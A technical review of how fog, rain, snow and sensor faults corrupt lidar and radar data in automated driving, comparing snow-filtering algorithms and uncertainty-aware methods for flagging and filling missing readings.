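# Uncertainty-aware imputation of corrupted lidar and radar data in automated driving

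## How lidar and radar see the road, and what weather does to them

An automated vehicle senses the road chiefly with cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar emits short pulses of laser light and radar emits radio waves. Both measure distance from the echoes, called returns. Fog, rain, snow, spray and dirt corrupt some of these returns, leaving readings that are missing or wrong. One remedy is imputation, which replaces a missing or rejected reading with an estimate based on the rest of the data. Uncertainty-aware imputation also indicates how far off each estimate may be, so the software that controls steering and braking can treat an estimate differently from a measurement.

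How well anyone can fill such gaps depends a good deal on which readings the weather removes, and that is a matter of physics.

### From echo to distance

A pulsed lidar measures the delay between a pulse and its echo. The light covers the distance to the target twice, so R = cΔt/2, where R is the distance, c the speed of light and Δt the delay. The echo from a car 30 metres ahead arrives after 200 nanoseconds. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) tested the Velodyne UltraPuck in a fog chamber. This lidar sweeps 32 lasers around a full circle and measures distance to within about 5 centimetres. The direction of each beam is known, so each distance gives a point in space, and the points from one sweep make up a point cloud. The same data can be stored as a range image, a grid with one cell per beam direction and the distance as its value. A lost return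 leaves an empty cell.

The receiver also picks up stray light and electronic noise, so the electronics usually register an echo only when the signal rises above a threshold. If one pulse produces several echoes, many sensors report only the strongest, though some report the last one as well. In fog, whether a target appears at all can depend on which echoes the sensor reports.

Most automotive radars work at around 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. They measure distance by transmitting a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily. When the echo returns, the transmitter is already at a higher frequency, and the further away the target, the larger the difference. The radar in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) sweeps 1.5 gigahertz in 51.2 microseconds, so a target at 15 metres produces a difference of roughly 2.9 megahertz.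 The width of the sweep determines the smallest gap in distance the radar can resolve, here 10 centimetres. Changes in the echo from one chirp to the next give the target's speed, and differences between the 16 receiving antennas give its direction.

From there the data passes through a chain of programs. A detector, nowadays a neural network, draws boxes around the cars and pedestrians it finds in the point cloud. A tracker links boxes from scan to scan and estimates the objects' speeds, a prediction program predicts where each object may go next, and a planner chooses a path and a speed. In this arrangement the planner usually receives a list of objects rather than the raw returns.

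### Missing, false and displaced readings

A reading is missing when a beam points at a real surface and no return comes back. Wet roads cause this in lidar because the water deflects the beam away from the sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes that dirt, mud or ice on the lidar's window also blocks the light. Unlike falling snow, mud blocks the same beam directions in scan after scan, so the next scan does not fill the gaps.

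False readings are returns from things that are not obstacles. In winter driving data that Yang and Bos collected in northern Michigan (*Beyond the Snowflakes*, 2026), falling snow accounted for 9% of the points in an average scan and 28% in the worst. Spray from vehicles is worse than snow in one way, because it hangs in clusters (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*, 2023), and detectors work by finding clusters of points. Sezgin and colleagues found that their radar also reported raindrops as detections, out to 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain.

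A displaced reading gives the wrong position for a real target. Li and colleagues tracked single laser beams aimed at a dark board 15 metres away while the fog in the chamber slowly cleared. The reported distance was far too short at first, then gradually rose to the true one. Such an error puts a phantom object close to the car and leaves a gap where the real one stands. Radar readings can be displaced too. Water on the sensor's cover can bend the rays, as *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) points out, and a bent ray may well give the wrong direction.

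### How much light survives fog

A simplified lidar equation shows why fog is so hard on the sensor. The received power is

P(R) = K · β/R² · exp(−2αR)

where K collects the properties of the device (pulse energy, lens area, efficiency) and β is the reflectivity of the target. The extinction coefficient α is the rate at which the air scatters and absorbs the beam, per metre. The 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice. Other weather changes the value of α and leaves the form alone; Alavi, Illing and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying automotive lidar system uncertainty in adverse weather*, for instance, derive models for dust storms and smog.

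In fog, α can be calculated from the visibility V, the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value. That definition means exp(−αV) = 0.05, so α = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. Both *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) and *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) set α this way in their fog simulations.

At a visibility of 50 metres, α is 3/50, or 0.06 per metre. For a target at 25 metres, the factor is exp(−2 × 0.06 × 25) = exp(−3), so about 5% of the signal remains after the round trip. For a target at 50 metres, it is exp(−6), or 0.25%. The R² in the equation adds the ordinary weakening with distance, so in this fog the echo from 50 metres is about 80 times weaker than the echo from 25 metres.

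A stronger laser adds little range because the signal decays exponentially with distance. At α = 0.06, doubling the power adds less than 6 metres. Eye-safety rules also cap the power, but they allow sensors at 1550 nanometres to emit more than the common 905-nanometre ones. Dreissig and colleagues say this gives the 1550-nanometre sensors better range in heavy fog.

Fog weakens the lidar's light, and droplets near the sensor also send back an echo of their own. Several benchmarks use the fog model from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner et al., 2021). *Robo3D* (2023), a set of artificial corruptions for testing detectors, applies this model to each point by comparing the weakened echo from the real target with the strongest echo from the fog. If the target's echo is stronger, the point stays in place but becomes dimmer; otherwise, it moves to a nearer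 position in the fog.

Attenuation alone would not explain one of Li and colleagues' results. One beam on their dark board, 15 metres away, gave the right distance only once visibility reached 77 metres, although by the equation about 31% of the light survives the round trip at that visibility. The sensor was reporting only the strongest echo, and the board reflects just 5% of the light that hits it, so the echo from thicker fog was probably stronger than the board's.

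The model assumes uniform fog, which is hard to produce even in a laboratory. In *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) set their chamber to a visibility of 20 metres but measured values from 17 to 23 metres. For a target at 10 metres, that difference alone changes the surviving signal by a factor of about 2.5.

### Why radar fares better in fog, and what it lacks

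Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres. A lidar's wavelength is about 1 micrometre, close enough to the droplet size for strong scattering. A radar's wavelength is about a hundred times larger than the biggest droplets, so the wave passes them almost undisturbed. With the formula and coefficients that Weihmayr and colleagues use for a 77-gigahertz radar, about 96% of the signal survives the round trip to a target at 50 metres when visibility is also 50 metres. For lidar the figure was 0.25%. A review, *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), modelled both sensors over 200 metres and also found radar largely unaffected by fog.

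Rain does weaken radar signals, because raindrops are millimetres across, comparable to the radar's wavelength. The standard formulas that Weihmayr and colleagues start from give a loss of about 30 decibels per kilometre for radar and 23 for lidar in a downpour of 98 millimetres an hour. These losses are modest at short range, and half of the radar signal still survives the round trip to a target 50 metres away. But when Sezgin and colleagues put both sensors in front of a car under artificial rain, the lidar lost far more of its information about the car than the radar did. The attenuation formulas leave out puddles, wet surfaces and drops close to the lens, which seem to account for much of rain's effect on lidar.

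Radar's long wavelength makes it less sharp. The angular width of a beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a 4-millimetre wave from a 10-centimetre antenna has a beam of about 0.04 radians, which is 2 metres across at a distance of 50 metres. Neighbouring beams of the UltraPuck lidar are less than 20 centimetres apart at that distance. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) describes from railway trials how two objects close together can merge into a single radar target. This would matter, for example, when a pedestrian is beside a parked van.

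Radar returns are also less clean. Buildings, trees and drops produce clutter, unwanted echoes that can hide a target. Radio waves bounce off smooth surfaces such as crash barriers, so an echo may reach the antenna indirectly, and the radar then shows a ghost target where there is nothing. A high number of detections can also mislead. At distances up to 15 metres in the heaviest rain, Weihmayr and colleagues counted more radar points on their pedestrian dummy than they expected, and they attributed the excess to the rain.

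### Losses in fog chambers

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) reported the best-known early measurements in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*. They tested four 905-nanometre lidars, two from Velodyne and two from Ibeo, in a climate chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that can hold fog at a chosen visibility. A person carried each test panel away from the sensors until the last lidar point on it disappeared. When visibility was below 40 metres, none of the four could detect a panel 25 metres away, even one that reflects 90% of the light. At a visibility of 40 metres and that distance, the equation gives a remaining signal of 2.4%.

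Bijelic and colleagues also tried changing the sensors' settings. Reading several echoes per pulse and adjusting the noise threshold together added a few metres of range. In fog, the sensors' automatic power control settled on average at level 5 of 7, perhaps because it reacted to bright early echoes from the fog. These are old devices, and newer lidars have better receivers, but their signal also weakens exponentially with distance in fog.

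Li and colleagues, in the same chamber, asked how clear the air must be before a given target appears at its true distance. They fitted a statistical model to 565 hand-picked measurements and checked its predictions against all 3,853 they had collected. For the darkest surfaces, the model predicts that visibility must be at least 80 metres for a target 10 metres away and 135 metres for one 25 metres away. For the brightest retroreflectors, the material used in traffic signs and number plates, it need only be 10 and 14 metres. The predictions for dark targets 20 to 25 metres away are off by 22 metres on average, but the difference between dark and bright surfaces is far larger.

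Sezgin and colleagues counted lidar returns from the ground in front of the sensor. A dry floor gave about 14,000 points per scan. Rain cut that to about 8,000, and fog with a visibility of 8 metres cut it to about 2,000. The radar produced many detections of the test car in every condition, though the fewest in heavy rain.

### Losses in detectors

Lost points matter to a driving system mainly because they can make the detector miss objects. Panwar and colleagues measured this effect in simulation with FogDrive, a dataset from July 2026. It contains 666 driving scenes, each in a clear version and in fog at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, with identical traffic. They trained the lidar detector TransFusion-L on different selections of foggy scenes and scored it by mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure from 0 to 100. A predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped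 the true one by at least half.

| Training data | mAP, light fog (165 m) | mAP, moderate fog (100 m) | mAP, dense fog (50 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog only | 91.3 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Dense fog only | 89.6 | 84.5 | 76.4 |
| Small mixture of all three | 92.8 | 87.4 | 78.3 |

Differences of a point or two between the rows may be chance, but the drop of 13 to 16 points from light to dense fog is not. That drop probably understates the harm. The evaluation covers only the area within 40 metres of the car, because the simulated lidar returned almost nothing beyond 36 metres in dense fog, so failing to detect a car at 60 metres does not lower the score. The fog also comes from the Hahner model, so these results show how a detector performs on the model's output but cannot confirm that the model is correct.

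Panwar and colleagues ran a camera detector on images from the same dataset and found that its score fell from 69 to 27 in dense fog. Removing the fog with the best of three programs raised the score to 44, while training the detector on foggy images instead raised it to 65. The program that reproduced the clear image most faithfully was not the one that helped the detector most, so at least for camera images, a repair that is closer to the original is not necessarily more useful to the next module.

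Yang and Bos ran five detectors, all trained on clear-weather scans, on 2,050 real lidar scans from snowy roads, and accuracy rose as the snowfall got heavier. Snow in the air still reduced accuracy, and filtering it out raised average precision by 6.72% on this dataset. But the cars in heavier snow also returned more points, and the number of points on a car largely determines whether a detector finds it. The extra points probably came from snow lying on the cars, which makes them bulkier and scatters light in all directions, including back toward the sensor. Smooth paint would reflect a slanting beam away from it.

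On a second dataset, from Canada, accuracy also rose with snowfall, and filtering barely improved it. Both evaluations covered only cars, so it is unclear whether the same holds for pedestrians. The result undermines any comparison of "snowy" with "clear" scenes that ignores how the objects in them differ.

Part of a detector's drop in performance in bad weather comes from its training rather than the sensor. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) describes a test in which the detector PV-RCNN was trained on different mixtures of data and then run on snowy scans. Adding synthetic snow to the training scans markedly improved the results, and the improvement was largest when real snowy scans were included too.

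### What the gaps have in common, and how to describe doubt

Imputation is the statistical term for filling in missing values, and it applies to driving data too. In the simplest case, a lidar beam hits a puddle and gives no return, the beams on either side measure the road at 20.1 and 20.3 metres, and the software fills in 20.2.

That works when the lost reading resembles its neighbours. Often it does not, because the data are what statisticians call missing not at random, meaning the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. In Li and colleagues' chamber, the lower half of the pedestrian dummy was much darker than the upper half, and was still barely visible to the lidar when other targets had already appeared. Distant targets are also more likely to be lost, because fog weakens the return exponentially with distance. The returns that survive fog therefore come mostly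 from near and bright objects. A program that fills the gaps with values typical of those returns will be biased towards near and bright objects, as will one trained only on scans with points deleted at random.

Two kinds of uncertainty follow from this. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a faint echo at 40 metres in fog could equally come from a cyclist or a thicker patch of fog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A detector trained without examples of cars under thick snow may fail to recognise one even in clear air, and more training data would help.

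Weather can cause both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *MUAD* (2022), a benchmark for uncertainty in driving, links aleatoric uncertainty to weather that was absent from the training data and epistemic uncertainty to unfamiliar objects. By the definitions above, the first link is doubtful, since more data could reduce the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar weather. Yang and Bos cite work on the Canadian dataset which concludes that snow causes both kinds. That seems right, because snowflakes destroy information and also produce scans unlike those in the training set. The distinction matters because retraining can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

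Calibration means that stated probabilities agree with how often the stated events occur. Suppose a program fills 1,000 empty cells of a range image and gives each one an interval that should contain the true distance with 90% probability. If the program is well calibrated, about 900 of the intervals contain it. If only 600 do, the program is overconfident, and a planner that relies on the intervals will drive too close to things. (Engineers also speak of calibration when they align sensors with one another, which is unrelated.)

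### When "no return" passes for "nothing there"

A lidar beam aimed at open sky gives no return, and one aimed at a dark coat in fog may give none either. Bijelic and colleagues explain that in normal operation, an echo below the noise level yields no point. The two cases therefore look identical in the point cloud, although only the second has an object in the beam's path. A return from a wall shows that the space the beam crossed to reach it is empty, but a missing return does not rule out an object too dim or too distant to register.

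The later stages of the chain tend not to distinguish missing returns from empty space. Many detectors divide space into small cells and skip those without points, so a pedestrian with no returns produces no box. The tracker may carry an earlier box forward for a few scans before dropping the object. Once the object is off the list, the predictor does not forecast its movement and the planner treats the lane as free. Noise filters, which delete suspected snow or fog from the scan, can add to the problem because deleting a displaced point leaves a hole that looks like empty space.

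Fog can limit a lidar's range even when nothing in the sensor is broken. Possenti and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but doesn't perform well enough for the situation. Fog falls under ISO 21448, and a self-test that looks only for defective parts can pass while the lidar cannot detect anything beyond 25 metres.

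How much this matters depends on speed. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a plausible value for a wet road, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 52 metres from 80. A lidar that reaches 25 metres is therefore barely sufficient at 50 kilometres an hour. At 80, a planner that treats the lack of returns beyond 25 metres as open road will start to brake about 27 metres too late.

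## Detecting which readings cannot be trusted

Software has to find a bad reading before it can replace it. A missing return leaves an empty cell. False returns are harder to find, because a snowflake four metres ahead gives a distance, a direction and a brightness, just as a car door would. Flagging marks such readings as unreliable, and most flagging programs then delete them.

If one of these programs, usually called filters, misses a clump of snowflakes, the detector may report an obstacle that does not exist and the car may brake for it. If a filter deletes real points, part of an obstacle disappears from the data. Missed snow lowers the filter's recall, which is the share of snow points it removes, and deleting real points lowers its precision, which is the share of removed points that were snow.

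### Outlier filters

Points on a surface lie close together while snowflakes are scattered, so the simplest filters delete isolated points. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) works like this:

1. For each point, find the k nearest neighbours and average the distances to them. Call this average d.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of d over the whole scan.
3. Set a threshold T = μ + sσ, where s is a constant that the engineer chooses.
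4. Delete every point whose d exceeds T.

A single threshold works badly on lidar data because the beams fan out. Beams 0.2 degrees apart hit a wall at points 3.5 centimetres apart if the wall is 10 metres away, and 21 centimetres apart if it is 60 metres away. SOR therefore tends to delete distant walls and keep dense snow near the sensor. Kurup and Bos (2021), in *DSOR*, made the threshold grow with the point's distance R from the sensor:

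T(R) = T · r · R

where r is a second constant. (One sentence in their paper states the deletion rule backwards, but the algorithm they print is correct.)

Suppose T is 0.3 metres, r is 0.05 per metre and k is 5, and a snowflake 5 metres away has an average neighbour distance of 0.2 metres. SOR keeps the snowflake, but DSOR deletes it because the DSOR threshold at 5 metres is only 0.075 metres. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart sideways and 0.5 degrees apart vertically, a point on a wall 60 metres away has an average neighbour distance of 0.36 metres. SOR deletes this point, while DSOR keeps it because its threshold at that distance is 0.9 metres.

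At most one beam per row, however, hits a thin pole 60 metres away. All the neighbours of a point on the pole therefore lie above or below it, at an average distance of 0.94 metres, and DSOR deletes the pole. Similarly, Kurup and Bos saw their filter remove poles, tree-tops and power lines more than 20 metres away in real scans.

The filter was tested on 100 scans from the Winter Adverse Driving dataSet (WADS), recorded in Michigan, in which every point has a label such as "car" or "falling snow". It removed 95.6% of the snow points (recall), but only 65.1% of the points it removed were snow (precision). An older filter, DROR, which counts each point's neighbours within a radius that grows with distance from the sensor, had lower recall (91.9%) but higher precision (71.5%).

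DSOR took 370 milliseconds per scan, too long for a lidar that delivers ten scans a second. Most of the time goes into finding neighbours, which takes hundreds of milliseconds for 100,000 points, according to *LiSnowNet* (2022). Gupta, Lilienthal and Andreasson later split the search over four processor threads and needed about 50 milliseconds for most such filters (*Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, 2025).

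Distance between points is not the only clue. Returns from snow and rain near the sensor are mostly dim, and Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, use this to set a separate threshold for each point:

T(i) = s · T · (1 − α · h)

Here s is a scaling constant, and h is 1 minus the point's brightness as a fraction of the brightest return in the scan, so dim points have an h near 1. The weight α depends on how common weather returns are at the point's distance:

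α = ρf(R) / (ρf(R) + 1)

where ρ stands for the severity of the weather and f is a probability curve that Yan and Bengtsson fitted to simulated rain and snow. The curve peaks at about 3 metres and is almost zero at 30.

With ρ set to 20, a value invented for illustration, a point 3 metres away gets 29% of the full threshold sT if its brightness is 5% of the maximum, and 85% if its brightness is 80%. At 30 metres, both points get almost the full threshold, because a dim return from that distance is more likely to come from a dark car than a snowflake. A dark coat 3 metres away also gives dim returns, but its points are only centimetres apart, so they should usually be kept. One weakness is that brightness is measured relative to the brightest return, so a single reflective road sign could make ordinary surfaces count as dim.

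On 170,882 labelled points from WADS, roughly one scan, IDSOR and DSOR both had a recall of 0.93, but IDSOR's precision was 0.91 and DSOR's was 0.83. DDIOR, an earlier filter that also uses brightness, removed 97% of the snow, but more than half of the points it deleted were not snow. Yan and Bengtsson had tuned every filter except DDIOR, so the comparison is unfair to it.

Another test added simulated rain to scans of a railway crossing. DSOR kept the vehicle and three pedestrians but completely deleted the signal towers, which IDSOR largely preserved. The WADS result is stronger evidence for IDSOR because the same simulator produced both this rain and the data for the curve f.

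### Learned filters

A neural network can learn to tell snow from surfaces using labelled examples, but labelling millions of points by hand is slow. *LIORNet* (Park and Shim, 2026) generates the labels with simple rules instead. It marks every dim point as a snow candidate, then rejects any candidate that has a reflectivity (a separate value the lidar supplies) above zero, lies on an edge in the range image, or has many close neighbours. An image-processing network then learns to reproduce the resulting labels from the distance, brightness and reflectivity in each cell, and outputs the probability that the cell contains snow.

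The edge rule matters most. When Park and Shim dropped its term from the training objective, precision fell from 0.67 to 0.20 and recall from 0.92 to 0.68. After the network runs, they apply a fixed rule that restores points more than 20 metres away, because snow rarely appears at that range. This raised precision from 0.47 to 0.67 and lowered recall from 0.96 to 0.92.

Their results on WADS can be compared with those of older methods. LIOR deletes points below a fixed brightness unless they have enough neighbours, and D-LIOR adapts the brightness limit to the snow. LiSnowNet is another neural network.

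| Filter | Precision | Recall | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| LIOR | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| D-LIOR | 0.92 | 0.88 | 8.7 |
| LiSnowNet | 0.95 | 0.84 | 201 |
| LIORNet | 0.67 | 0.92 | 43.5 |

Both networks run faster than any current lidar requires. Which is better depends on the relative weight given to precision and recall. Park and Shim argue that recall matters more, because snow makes up a small part of a scan and the important structures survive in their example images. Their score therefore weights recall far above precision, and LIORNet ranks first on it. With equal weights, LiSnowNet scores 0.89 and LIORNet 0.78.

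The argument is hard to accept given the numbers behind the two scores. In a scan with 10,000 snow points, LIORNet would remove 9,200 of them along with about 4,500 real points, while LiSnowNet would remove 8,420 and about 430 real points. LIORNet would therefore remove 780 more snow points but also about 4,000 more real points, and the scores do not show which objects those real points belonged to.

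Learned filters also depend on their training data. *Self-supervised multi-echo point cloud denoising in snowfall* (Seppänen, Ojala and Tammi, 2024) compared several filters on SnowyKITTI, a set of semi-synthetic snow scans. The measure was intersection over union, the number of points correctly marked as snow divided by the number that are snow, marked as snow, or both. The network 4DenoiseNet scored about 0.98 and DROR 0.45. But when Gupta and colleagues tested a 4DenoiseNet trained on SnowyKITTI on WADS, which contains real snow, it performed worse than DROR. They attributed this to the different amounts of snow in the two datasets. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

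Rule-based filters have a similar problem with unfamiliar sensors. Park and Shim applied theirs, without retuning, to snow scans from South Korea, Sweden and Denmark. DROR deleted most of the valid points because its search radius did not suit the lidar, and LIOR left much of the snow in because its brightness limit was also unsuitable.

Scores from different papers are hardly comparable, even for the same filter on the same dataset. For DROR on WADS, Kurup and Bos report a recall of 92%, Yan and Bengtsson 87%, Park and Shim 75%, and Gupta and colleagues more than 90%. Reported running times range from about 50 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds. The groups used different scans, settings and code, so scoring a few points higher than a filter in another paper is weak evidence that a filter is better.

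*DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) combines the filter and the detector in one network. It correctly classified more than 99.9% of real points in snow, rain and light fog, but only about 97% in dense fog, where scans already contain the fewest real points.

### Snowflakes removed and objects lost

Precision and recall weight every point equally, so large surfaces such as roads and buildings dominate them. In a scan of 100,000 points, for example, a child standing 20 metres from the car might account for 30. These numbers are invented, though 30 points is plausible for a child at that distance with the beam spacing used above.

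| Points (invented) | In the scan | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 9,000 | 8,500 | 500 |
| Real surfaces, including the child | 91,000 | 500 | 90,500 |
| The child alone | 30 | 24 | 6 |

Precision is 8,500 out of 9,000, or 94.4%, and recall is the same. The filter keeps 99.5% of all real points but deletes 80% of the points on the child, 24 in all. Keeping those 24 points would have raised precision only to 94.7%, a difference that is easy to miss in a table of results.

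A better test would report the share of points that survive on each object, by type and distance. Gupta and colleagues come closest to this by counting how many points each filter wrongly removed from vehicles, pedestrians and cycles. DROR and DSOR wrongly removed fewer of these points than the filters based on brightness.

They also measured how much of the lidar's range remains after filtering. In snow, SOR and the fixed-radius filter ROR cut the range by 60 to 70%, while DROR and DSOR cut it by about 3%. In simulated dense fog, however, even DROR and DSOR cut it by 60%. Few returns from distant objects survive such fog, and those that do are isolated, so outlier filters delete them. Fog's false returns, by contrast, form a dense wall near the sensor and have many neighbours. The brightness filters cut the range by less than 1% because they work only within a certain distance of the sensor.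 Limiting DROR and DSOR in the same way seems an obvious improvement, and Gupta and colleagues recommend it.

Most papers on filters do not run an object detector on the cleaned scans. Kurup and Bos, Yan and Bengtsson, Park and Shim, and Seppänen and colleagues all score individual points and support the scores with pictures. Kurup and Bos show a scan in which snow hides two oncoming cars from a simple clustering detector, but they do not report how often filtering lets the detector find such cars.

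Two of the studies measured object detection. Gupta and colleagues found that the filters with distance-dependent thresholds improved detection of vehicles and people in snow and in simulated fog. In the fog data, they counted only objects with more than ten points, which excluded the sparsest objects.

The other study is by Yang and Bos, who removed snow with DSOR followed by a brightness filter. As described earlier, this clearly helped car detection on their Michigan data but hardly helped on the Canadian data. They suggest that detectors can ignore moderate snow but not the densest, and the Michigan scans contain up to 19,386 snow points, compared with 4,447 in the Canadian ones. But differences in training could also explain the result. The detectors for the Canadian data were first trained on half of that dataset, with the snow filtered out, whereas those for the Michigan data were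 trained only on another dataset in clear weather. Better car detection also doesn't show that the filter keeps the points from a pedestrian or a pole, which has a smaller surface than a car.

### A degree of doubt for each reading

A filter that deletes a point also throws away any doubt about it. The alternative is to keep the point and attach a number. If p is the probability that a point is snow, K the cost of keeping a snowflake and L the cost of losing a real point, deletion pays only when pK > (1 − p)L, or

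p > L / (L + K)

If losing a real point is nine times as bad as keeping a snowflake, the software should delete only points whose probability p of being snow is above 90%. This ratio can vary within a scan, because a lost point in the lane ahead may mean a missed pedestrian, while one above the rooftops hardly matters. The software can adjust the threshold for each region only if it has kept p rather than reducing it to a yes or no.

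*SmartRainNet* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses neighbouring measurements to estimate the likelihood of each distance that a lidar measures in rain. It is a mixture density network, which predicts a probability curve, possibly with several peaks, instead of a single value. At the edge of a parked van, for instance, the curve might have one peak at 12 metres for the van and another at 30 metres for the wall behind it. A reading near either peak gets a high density, and a reading of 5 metres gets a low one and is therefore suspect. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on artificial and natural rain data and demonstrated three applications. They propose that perception and localisation programs rely less on the doubtful measurements.

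Seppänen and colleagues later used a related idea for snow. They train two networks together. One predicts a point's distance R from its neighbours, without access to the point itself. The other does have access to the point, and outputs a score o for how badly the first network will do. Leaving out a term that gives similar points similar scores, the training minimises

5 · |error| / (R · exp(o)) + o

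A high score shrinks the first term, which reduces the penalty where the network predicts a large error. The second term stops the network from giving every point a high score. Setting the derivative with respect to o to zero gives exp(o) = 5 · |error| / R, so the score ends up as the logarithm of five times the expected relative error. Seppänen and colleagues delete points with a score above zero, which corresponds to an expected error of more than about 20% of the distance, or 2 metres for a point 10 metres away.

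The score measures how poorly a point fits its surroundings. Snow can cause a poor fit, but so can an isolated pole. Seppänen and colleagues use the score only to decide which points to delete, and they do not check whether it is calibrated, meaning whether it matches the errors that actually occur.

Their method can also recover real points that snow has hidden. When a snowflake blocks only part of a beam, the rest of the light may reach a car behind it and produce a second echo. The method can then replace the snow point with this second echo, which is measured rather than estimated. On 500 hand-labelled scans, its snow labels had an intersection over union of 0.79 with the true ones, compared with 0.27 for a version of DROR adapted to several echoes. For the recovered points, the scores were closer, at 0.98 and 0.95. The method needs a lidar that reports more than one echo per pulse, and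 the data here contained only two.

Alavi and colleagues provide formulas for the extinction coefficient α, and for the light that particles scatter back to the sensor, in fog, rain, snow, dust and smog. They built these formulas into the driving simulator CARLA and compared its output with published measurements. The model predicts what a lidar should receive in given weather. It does not assign an uncertainty to each reading from a moving car, so the paper's title uses "uncertainty" in a different sense.

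Such a model could still help interpret missing returns. Alavi and colleagues cite reflectivities of about 80% for white cars and 4% for black ones. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the lidar equation implies that a sensor that can just detect a black car at 25 metres can detect a white one at about 41 metres. Between those distances, an empty cell makes a white car unlikely but is no evidence against a black one. The software would need to know the visibility to apply this on the road. Even that may not be enough, because the available formulas give different extinction for the same visibility. Alavi and colleagues compare three formulas, and the one for radiation fog, which forms on clear, windless nights, gives the highest extinction.

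### Faults of a whole sensor

Sometimes the fault is in the sensor rather than in individual readings. A November 2026 review by Possenti and colleagues sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into five categories by cause. They released it with a toolkit of 94 routines that insert such faults into recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar.

| Category | Example | How to detect it | Routines: camera, lidar, radar |
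|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The lidar's laser loses power with age | Health indicators for each sensor, comparison with other sensors | 15, 8, 3 |
| Environmental | Mud on the lidar's window | As for hardware | 13, 10, 11 |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts the sensor's mounting | Checks that the sensors agree on positions | 4, 2, 3 |
| Software | The sensor sends an old frame again | Checks of timestamps and frame order | 6, 4, 6 |
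| Synergistic (several causes combined) | A worn lidar scanner in fog | Tests for single faults may miss it | 3, 3, 3 |

Some of these faults leave every point looking normal. In one lidar routine, the sensor repeats its last good scan. In another, scans arrive up to 0.8 seconds late, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 11 metres in that time. No outlier filter would flag such a scan, because it shows real walls and cars, without snow. A timestamp check could catch it immediately. Dirt on the window takes longer to diagnose because the software needs many scans of the same beams to tell a dirty patch from a passing object.

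Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, makes faults harder to notice. Many fusion networks give less weight to a degraded sensor, so object detection may stay accurate while the lidar gets worse. Possenti and colleagues point out that this masks the fault without identifying the faulty sensor. Suppose that mud covers half of the lidar's window and the camera compensates. The car drives normally until low sun blinds the camera, leaving no working sensor to cover that side. Had the software identified the lidar fault earlier, the car could have slowed down or asked for the window to be cleaned. Tesla's degradation detection, which US regulators have examined, is meant to recognise when a camera's view is impaired.

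Giving a sensor less weight also does not correct a calibration fault. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to the side. Each sensor's data looks normal on its own, and only a comparison between sensors reveals the error.

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison may not show which. A third sensor can identify the faulty one if the third sensor is itself working. Possenti and colleagues describe a diagnosis method by Jin and colleagues that inserts faults into camera and lidar data and uses the radar as the reference, assuming that the radar has no faults. This assumption is doubtful in wet snow, because slush can cover the radar as well as the other sensors.

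Researchers could use the toolkit to measure how often and how quickly diagnosis programs catch such faults, because it labels every altered frame with the type of fault, the affected part and one of four severity levels. So far, Possenti and colleagues have only illustrated the routines on single frames from Boreas, a Canadian driving dataset, and have not matched the severity levels to measurements of damaged sensors. For example, the lidar fog routine dims the returns and removes those beyond the visibility distance. At a visibility just under 40 metres, it would keep returns from almost 40 metres away, whereas the lidars that Bijelic and colleagues tested could not detect even a bright panel at 25 metres. Possenti and colleagues say that the formula only sets the severity and does not model the lidar's range. A diagnosis program that catches every "severe" fog fault in the toolkit may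 therefore still miss real fog that blinds the sensor.

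## Filling gaps in a lidar scan

Lost returns leave empty cells in a scan, and deleting snow leaves more. Averaging the neighbouring cells fills these gaps well on open road but fails at the edges of objects. If the cell on the left contains a return from a parked van at 12 metres and the cell on the right contains one from a wall at 30 metres, the average places the new point at 21 metres, in the empty space between the van and the wall.

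Neural networks trained on many scans make this mistake less often, but they still make it because most of them also blend neighbouring cells. One way to find the floating points is to run the network many times on the same scan and see where its outputs differ.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Shan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation-based Lidar Super-resolution for Ground Vehicles*, set out to turn the scan of a 16-row lidar into the scan that a 64-row lidar would have produced from the same spot. Three out of every four rows are therefore missing. Their method works like this:

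1. Project the scan onto a range image of 16 rows and 1,024 columns.
2. Run a neural network that outputs an image of 64 rows, with a random selection of its units switched off.
3. Repeat this 50 times, with a new random selection each time.
4. For each cell, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the 50 distances.
5. Keep μ if σ < 0.03μ. Otherwise, set the cell to zero.
6. Turn every cell that is not zero into a point.

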